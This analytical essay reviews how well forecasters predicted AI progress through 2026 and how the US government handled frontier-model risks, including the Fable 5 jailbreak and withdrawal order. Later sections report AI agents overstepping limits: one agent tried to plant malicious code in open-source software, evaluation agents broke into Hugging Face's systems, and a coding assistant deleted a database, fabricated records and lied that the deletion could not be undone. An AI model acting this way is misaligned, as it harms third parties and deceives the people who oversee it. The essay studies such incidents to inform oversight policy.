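In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Two of his questions were about how language models would score by 30 June 2022 on MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The best model at the time scored 6.9 per cent on MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent on MATH and 57.1 per cent on MMLU. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt 2022) reported actual scores of 50.3 per cent on MATH and about 68 per cent on MMLU, both in the far tails of the forecasts. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50 per cent until 2025.

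The forecasters were unlucky with the date, because Google's Minerva model set the MATH record on the day the question closed. Had it closed a day earlier, when the record was about 7 per cent, the forecast would have looked slightly too high. But the forecast was still poor, because it gave almost no probability to a result like Minerva's. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to forecast MATH performance in 2026. Even for that year, the group gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3 per cent.

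Much of the evidence for this jump did not exist when the forecasters answered. Minerva was trained on a large amount of mathematical text, wrote out its working step by step, and gave the answer it reached most often over many attempts. Researchers did not publish the work that made the last two methods standard until 2022. There was evidence that such jumps happen, though. A reader of Steinhardt's article pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, an older language test, had risen from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year.

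In July 2022 Steinhardt forecast results for the following June by listing the ways models might improve and estimating how much each would add. He reported in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) that the MATH result, 69.6 per cent, was slightly below his median forecast and that the MMLU result was somewhat above his median. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. None of these forecasters over-corrected, unlike American agencies after Sputnik. Steinhardt's method gives some support to the idea that data is more useful to someone with a hypothesis, but two test scores are limited evidence.

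### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for forecasts on 172 questions about AI, pandemics, climate and nuclear war. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had put on what happened in AI:

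| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The median expert expected the olympiad gold in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. A single burst of progress in language models would make all four outcomes more likely, so the forecasters' misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

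The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were at least thirty times the actual amount. So a general reluctance to believe in new technology does not explain their errors about AI.

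The superforecasters made a plainer mistake in their first forecasts for MATH. They gave only a 5 per cent chance that the score would exceed 55 per cent in 2024, although Minerva reached 50 per cent at about the time they were answering. Steinhardt suggests that some of them ran out of time, and that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva. The superforecasters raised their estimates later in the tournament.

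### Sudden jumps and steady gains

Forecasting would be much harder if AI systems acquired abilities without improving gradually first. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, reported that this sometimes happens. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply.

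Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities on one large collection of tests came from two scoring methods, both of which gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they scored arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the same models improved smoothly. They also made ordinary image-recognition models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a stricter scoring method.

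The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer is then $p^{20}$.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 85% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Someone who saw only the right-hand column would notice little change for three generations of models and then a jump. If they had also seen the left-hand column, they could have calculated the right-hand figure for 95 per cent when the left-hand figure was still 85.

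The jump is still real for anyone who needs the whole answer, because one false step invalidates a proof and one bad line can stop a program from running. But the Stanford reply shows that many jumps are predictable if someone measures the right thing beforehand, which helps with warning.

Later work found that capabilities are not always easy to forecast. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predict text, instead of by size, and found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance level up to a threshold, even with smoother scores. Schaeffer and others showed that multiple-choice results are hard to forecast because they depend on how much probability the model gives each wrong answer. But Charlie Snell and colleagues found that giving a small model extra training on a task makes the ability appear earlier. They used this to predict, in some cases, when models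 trained with up to four times as much computing power would acquire it. This gives little warning, because companies have often increased computing power by more than four times from one generation to the next.

### Forecasts for 2025 and early 2026

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most of those with experience in the field had five years of it or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

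| Measure | At the time | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
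| Americans naming technology as the main national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021, and they erred in both directions. Forecasters were too low on hacking partly because they expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might bring more scrutiny. They were too high on software, where some had reasoned that scores usually rise quickly once they start climbing. The starting figure for revenue was months out of date, but according to Epoch AI that explains only part of the error. The median forecaster gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI did raise it.

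The survey attracted enthusiasts, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, LEAP, has a broader membership of over 330 experts and about 60 superforecasters. LEAP's forecasts were lower. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the panel's survey closed, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

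In spring 2026 the panel forecast AI "time horizons". A time horizon is the length of software task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. At 80 per cent reliability the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute's summary, records that Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had finished. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's mid-January forecast of time horizons already looked clearly too low by early March.

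### The proofs of 2026

The largest forecasting errors concerned mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts and 58 superforecasters between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median forecast in both groups was about a 20 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030. The median expert forecast for 2040 was 60 per cent, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

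On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, using computing power and electricity worth at least $10 million. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the company's Claude model. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day (MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026)).

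The panel's 20 per cent forecast was better than it looks, because the question counted a problem as solved only once the Clay institute had recognised the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication, so a solution had to appear by the end of 2028 to count by 2030. Spread evenly over the time available, a 20 per cent chance implies about a 7 per cent chance of a solution in the first year, and one appeared just before that year ended. Some panellists may have thought a solution more likely but expected slow approval, since the institute had taken seven years to recognise the only previous solution.

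Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, gave a 40 per cent probability for 2030. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says a remark by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind influenced his estimate most. Hassabis had said in early 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away, and Mayland had to decide whether this was a serious forecast or publicity. A rival company found the solution only a few months later than Hassabis had suggested.

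Forecasters had less excuse for underestimating AI in the autumn, after a run of mathematical results. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in May an OpenAI model settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. The Navier–Stokes problem followed in September, and in October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. Yet superforecasters put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10 per cent, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Metaculus forecast moved from the 2040s in July to about 2035 just before the proof. Mowshowitz warns that many users do not update their forecasts,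 so the crowd's real estimate was probably somewhat earlier, but still far from 2026.

After the proof, some people may have over-corrected. Within about a week, the betting-market odds that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50 per cent. P versus NP is another Millennium problem. Mowshowitz calls the rise an overreaction, though he thinks 5 per cent was too low.

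### Predictions that came too early

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions about AI. By September it had settled five, judging four wrong and one, that AI would win olympiad gold, correct. In the four wrong predictions, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary, Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90 per cent of code in 2025, Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce. The site does not name its graders, and it selects the most prominent predictions, so its record is weak evidence of how often forecasts fail in general, but it does show why a listener might have discounted Hassabis.

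Mathematicians who doubted such claims were often right for a while. In March 2025 Daniel Litt of Toronto mocked AI hype and accepted a bet on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a leading mathematics journal. He conceded in August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

Official expectations moved even faster than the experts'. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that it now expected this "already next year". Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), who quote her in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, thought AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert said 2050, using a strict definition that requires AI to outdo most professionals in every desk job.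 Von der Leyen's forecast is too vague to score, but it seems right for mathematics and premature for much else. Williams notes that a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Noise in the measurements

Test scores are noisy evidence, and several kinds of noise predictably raise them. A model may have seen the questions, or very similar ones, during training. When researchers at Scale AI wrote new problems in the style of a popular arithmetic test, several models did noticeably worse on them, though the leading models did about as well as on the original. Scores also depend on the rules. In the summer of 2023, the best MATH score under Steinhardt's rules was 69.6 per cent. A version trained on data those rules forbade scored about ten points higher, and a model allowed to run code, which makes many contest problems much easier, scored 84.3 per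 cent.

Other tests make models look less able than they are. Asking Google's PaLM model to write out its reasoning raised its score on arithmetic word problems from about 18 to 57 per cent without further training, so testing it the old way would have missed most of what it could do. Saturation also hides progress. Between 5 and 10 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are probably faulty, and the models Epoch AI has tried have together solved 87 per cent of the problems. A model that scores 81 per cent therefore has little room to show improvement.

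Scores on small tests can jump by chance. The hard programming set that GPT-5.2 "passed" at 33 per cent had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 58 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval). A reader of the institute's article also noted that earlier models had each solved only one problem, but had solved three different problems between them.

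Publicity and disappointment can also mislead observers. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had only found existing solutions that he did not know about. The company's next announcement about Erdős was true, but anyone who remembered the first had some reason to doubt it. Many commentators found GPT-5 underwhelming, and some concluded that progress had stalled, but Negele and colleagues point out that its scores on several benchmarks were in line with the trend.

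Surveys also introduce errors. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, one LEAP question asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid" as the description of AI progress in 2030, but the report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. If every panellist saw a 30 per cent chance of rapid progress, they might reasonably expect almost nobody to choose "rapid".

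AI may eventually forecast better than people. By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on a test of general forecasting, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, although the human forecasts dated from 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that professionals beat the best AI team, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a flaw in such rankings. If many questions depend on one election, a system that bets everything on one winner has a good chance of topping the table, while one that honestly reports its uncertainty does not. AI did no better than people on the question that mattered here. Asked how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within 40 days,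 Claude gave 0.05 per cent and called anything above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz points out that it failed to consider why someone might be asking.

### Missing evidence or misjudged evidence

The forecasters had plenty of evidence that AI was improving quickly, and from 2022 they had repeated evidence that their own estimates were too low. Most of them gave this too little weight. LEAP's members revised their views only slightly between summer 2025 and spring 2026. The experts' average rating of AI's expected importance by 2040 rose by 0.2 on a ten-point scale. The superforecasters who gave another Millennium problem a 10 per cent chance of being solved had just seen one solved, and the fact that a problem had gone unsolved by mathematicians for 167 years was no longer good evidence of how long machines would take to solve it.

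Forecasters had much less evidence about particular jumps. By Alpöge's account, the decisive work on the Riemann hypothesis took place between 6 October and 16 November. Outsiders could have followed only the OpenAI result that began it. A better forecaster might have given a probability of 30 per cent instead of 10, but no outsider could have named the problem and the month. In warning theory, this is strategic warning without tactical warning, as there had been before Sputnik.

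Some of the missing evidence existed but was private. A participant in two of the 2022 forecasting contests later wrote that he had left the MMLU question blank because he already knew GPT-4's score, many months before the public did. One reader suggested that he should have used what he knew, but another objected that people who test unreleased models have promised to keep the results secret.

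## What governments knew about frontier AI models in 2026

Forecasters outside AI companies rarely see unreleased models, but the US government saw some in 2026. In April, Anthropic consulted American security agencies about Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and exploit them without human help. On 12 June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer models of the same class, three days after it had released one of them to the public. Officials had known for about two months how good such models were at hacking. In June they learned that someone had got past the public model's safeguards.

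### What officials knew before the order

Anthropic first gave Mythos to 12 American companies so that they could fix flaws in their own software before hackers found them. As Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*, Anthropic added about 40 more in consultation with security agencies, and the government later approved 111 further organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the firm quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but the episode damaged trust. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse, on 9 June.

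The US government also knew about Fable 5 in advance. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it spent the weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release date several times and heard no objection. Another source close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). All these accounts come from the company's side, and officials have not published their own.

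After the launch, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way to get past the model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

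The administration and Anthropic describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and would not explain the threat. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, even a member of Anthropic's staff, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models for everyone.

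### Whether the evidence justified the order

The order cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had tested the jailbreak only on known flaws and on flaws they had planted themselves (Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*). Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, which would be a much stronger reason to act. But it was unclear what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with it (Fortune, 2026).

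The jailbreak alone was weak evidence that the safeguards were poor. Anthropic had said at the launch that narrow jailbreaks were possible and that probably no company could prevent them all. Suppose testers would find a jailbreak in 95 per cent of models with good safeguards and in 99 per cent of models with poor ones. An official who initially saw a 30 per cent chance that Fable's safeguards were poor should then have raised that estimate to about 31 per cent.

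A better argument for the order is that even good safeguards were not enough for a model this capable. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos should go through the government first, so that the government could strengthen its defences. That may be right, but it was just as good a reason to object before 9 June, when doing so would have been much less disruptive.

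Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed this work to another part of the department and mentioned CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. If the evaluation came before the release, it is unclear why nobody objected then. If it followed Jassy's call, officials finished it in about a day. Kessler also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order. His bureau was relying on another office's assessment. American agencies had also relied on one another before India's 1974 nuclear test, though in this case the other office may have done the work.

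The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, as DW reported. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear why officials had changed their minds. The quick reversal suggests a false alarm but does not prove one. Nobody could use the jailbreak on Fable while it was offline, so the lack of a known attack in those weeks is weak evidence that the threat was not real, as was the quiet after Israel's alert of May 1973.

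As the theory predicts, the companies had the best evidence about the jailbreak, but the government had enough evidence about the model's abilities. It seems not to have decided in advance how strong the safeguards on such a model had to be.

### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed an executive order meant to give the government an earlier look at such models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which the NSA's director would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Within the same period, agencies were to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days.

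The 30-day period in the executive order comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. News reports often describe it as 30 days before public release, but the public may get the model later than that. A draft of the order had asked for up to 90 days before public release, but industry representatives argued that this would slow them down, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

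The framework has gaps as a warning system. It covers hacking, so a sudden advance in biology or AI research would not qualify a model. A developer may give less than 30 days' access, or none. The access period is also tied to the model's release, by which time the company may have been using it internally for months.

Outsiders cannot judge the rest because the administration has not published the framework, which it finished around 1 August. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on 1 September for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Despite an agreement with the group that month, the government declined to produce the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The government's index of the records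 it found lists 30, totalling 60 pages, all withheld in full (Bot Mutiny 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*). The framework is seven pages long. Outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

### Agents that acted against their developers' intentions

That summer, several AI agents did things their developers had not intended. Jen Easterly, who led the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, describes two cases in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). In one, an Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software. In the other, a group of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and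 took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them. According to Easterly, neither case did serious harm.

OpenAI took several days to realise that the intruders were its own agents. Hugging Face could see the intrusion, and OpenAI presumably had records of its agents' activity, but nobody connected the two at first. This weakens the assumption that a developer always has the best evidence about its own models. A government that relied entirely on OpenAI's reports would have learned of the intrusion later than Hugging Face did.

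In the Hugging Face case, the agents did something they were not supposed to do and showed that they could break into a working company's systems without human direction. Officials who classified the case only as a safety failure would miss this evidence of the agents' ability.

### Two proposals for earlier warning

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology proposed a system for monitoring the risk that people lose control of AI. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift from safe behaviour. Observers would use reports of these to judge which of six levels the risk had reached. At level 0 nobody has seen such behaviour, and at level 1 it appears only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that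 agree, and level 3 covers a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm, and at level 5 the means of control have failed.

In August 2026, Easterly proposed a council that would meet weekly. Technical leaders from the main AI companies would join senior intelligence and security officials to discuss incidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities, including those of Chinese and open-weight models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what the government should do now if it were true. She thinks the council would need no new agency or law.

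| | Institute for Security and Technology | Easterly's council |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off an alarm | Behaviour that fits the description of a higher level | The council's judgement at its weekly meeting |
| Who must act | Nobody in particular | One senior White House official, who could order tests or an emergency response |
| How it handles false alarms | No rule for lowering the level | Each assessment gives evidence for and against, but nobody reviews past alarms |
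| Whether it would catch a capability jump | Rarely, unless the AI also misbehaves | Yes, if someone at the table knows and reports it |

The descriptions of the levels are too loose to settle a dispute. One of the institute's examples is an AI coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025 after its users had told it to change nothing. It then invented more than 4,000 user records and falsely said that nobody could undo the deletion. The institute connects this behaviour with deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case has features that appear in the description of level 4: three indicators at once, concealment and measurable harm. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) says that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. A small, contained accident belongs at a lower level by that test. The institute declined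 to say what the current level was, and two careful readers could disagree by two levels.

The scale's lowest levels are also already ruled out, because the institute finds that all seven behaviours have appeared across experiments, research and real use, and no later event can change that. Officials would therefore start with a warning already in effect, and they might come to ignore it. A scale based on, for example, how often each behaviour occurs per million hours of use could fall as well as rise.

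A more basic limitation is that the warning system is designed to detect disobedience. Fable 5 caused alarm in June because of what it might do for people who asked. An obedient model that could break into any bank would trigger none of the seven indicators. There are narrow exceptions, as the institute's drift category includes a future case in which an AI improves itself, and level 3 mentions known misbehaviour becoming more sophisticated. Focusing on disobedience is reasonable for a system about loss of control, but governments would need something else to detect jumps in capability. The institute acknowledges other limits, including that by level 4 the AI involved may already be in wide use.

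Easterly's council would do better on capability, and it makes one person responsible for acting. She drew the idea partly from the attacks of 11 September 2001, which she attributes to a failure to put the available signs together. Her other examples are the Challenger explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown. All four ended in disaster so, like the five historical cases, they can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate.

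That matters because the council must produce a dangerous scenario every week. If 5 per cent of its meetings led to a false alarm, the White House official would receive two or three a year on average, with a 93 per cent chance of at least one. The official would also get used to reading about disasters that did not happen, much as colleagues learn to ignore a devil's advocate. Easterly does not propose it, but the council could reduce this problem by giving each scenario a probability and sharing its record with its members every year.

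A weekly meeting would also depend on competitors telling the truth about themselves and one another. Easterly points out that rival companies shared information about threats in a programme she ran at her old agency, though she calls that work imperfect and hard. But it is easier for a company to report a foreign hacker than its own model, and it might exaggerate the danger of a rival's. A weekly meeting also could not have handled the Fable episode in time, since only three days passed between release and withdrawal, but the participants could have agreed in May on what would count as an unacceptable weakness.

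### Reporting deadlines in California and New York

State laws require companies to report some incidents. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours.

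The shorter deadline is better for warning, but it would not have helped while OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and began during an evaluation, so OpenAI might not have had to report it in California.

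Neither law treats a model's new ability as an incident. California comes closer, because it separately requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. This is the only one of these arrangements that is both mandatory and aimed at models before release. But if a model's abilities jumped just after one summary, officials might not learn of it until the next.

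### The case against early alarms

The June order shows that acting on a false alarm can do more than commercial harm, because it restricted Fable 5, which helped people defend computers as well as attack them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, and Moussouris argued that defenders need models that can find flaws in this way. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but its reasoning is sound because no company can prevent every jailbreak.

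A review before release is less burdensome. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared it for broad release on about 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. This delayed public access by about 12 days. A 30-day delay would be more serious, because by Raschka's count the best open-weight model was only 93 days behind in December. But a company can avoid most of the delay if the government tests the model while the company is still running its own tests.

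There are good reasons to keep some details secret. A published list of the abilities that trigger a review could help an adversary or a careless developer stay just below the threshold, much as India learned what to hide from the American protest of 1995. But this does not explain why the names of participating companies or the legal basis must be secret too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* criticises private orders for leaving the industry and the public unable to tell what the threat is. Other developers could not learn from the June order what to fix. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules, since open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from counting the government's false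 alarms.

Harsh responses can also discourage warnings. Amazon reported a weakness, and within a day the government had forced a company in which Amazon had invested at least $13 billion to withdraw its most powerful models. Other testers may now hesitate to tell officials about a jailbreak, and developers may prefer not to look for one. No source has shown that this is happening, but the incentive is clear. Testers and developers are more likely to keep reporting weaknesses if the government usually responds with another test or a temporary limit on access.

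The most serious objection is that an administration could use the framework to favour a friendly company or punish a critic. The executive order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the framework. The left-leaning Center for American Progress and, from the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both call the result licensing in all but name. Such abuse is plausible because the government had put Anthropic on a security blacklist earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. There is no proof that this dispute caused the June order, which the NSA's worries about Mythos could also explain.

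The legal basis is doubtful too. Mayer Brown, a law firm, points out that the Commerce Department had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would probably be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

These objections are mostly to unchecked power and secret rules, and few of the critics think the government should be unable to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic's statement supports such a power if the process is transparent and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions subject to disclosure and court review. Those conditions would make it harder to issue a hasty order. They would also create a public record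 of alarms, the first step in finding out how many are false.
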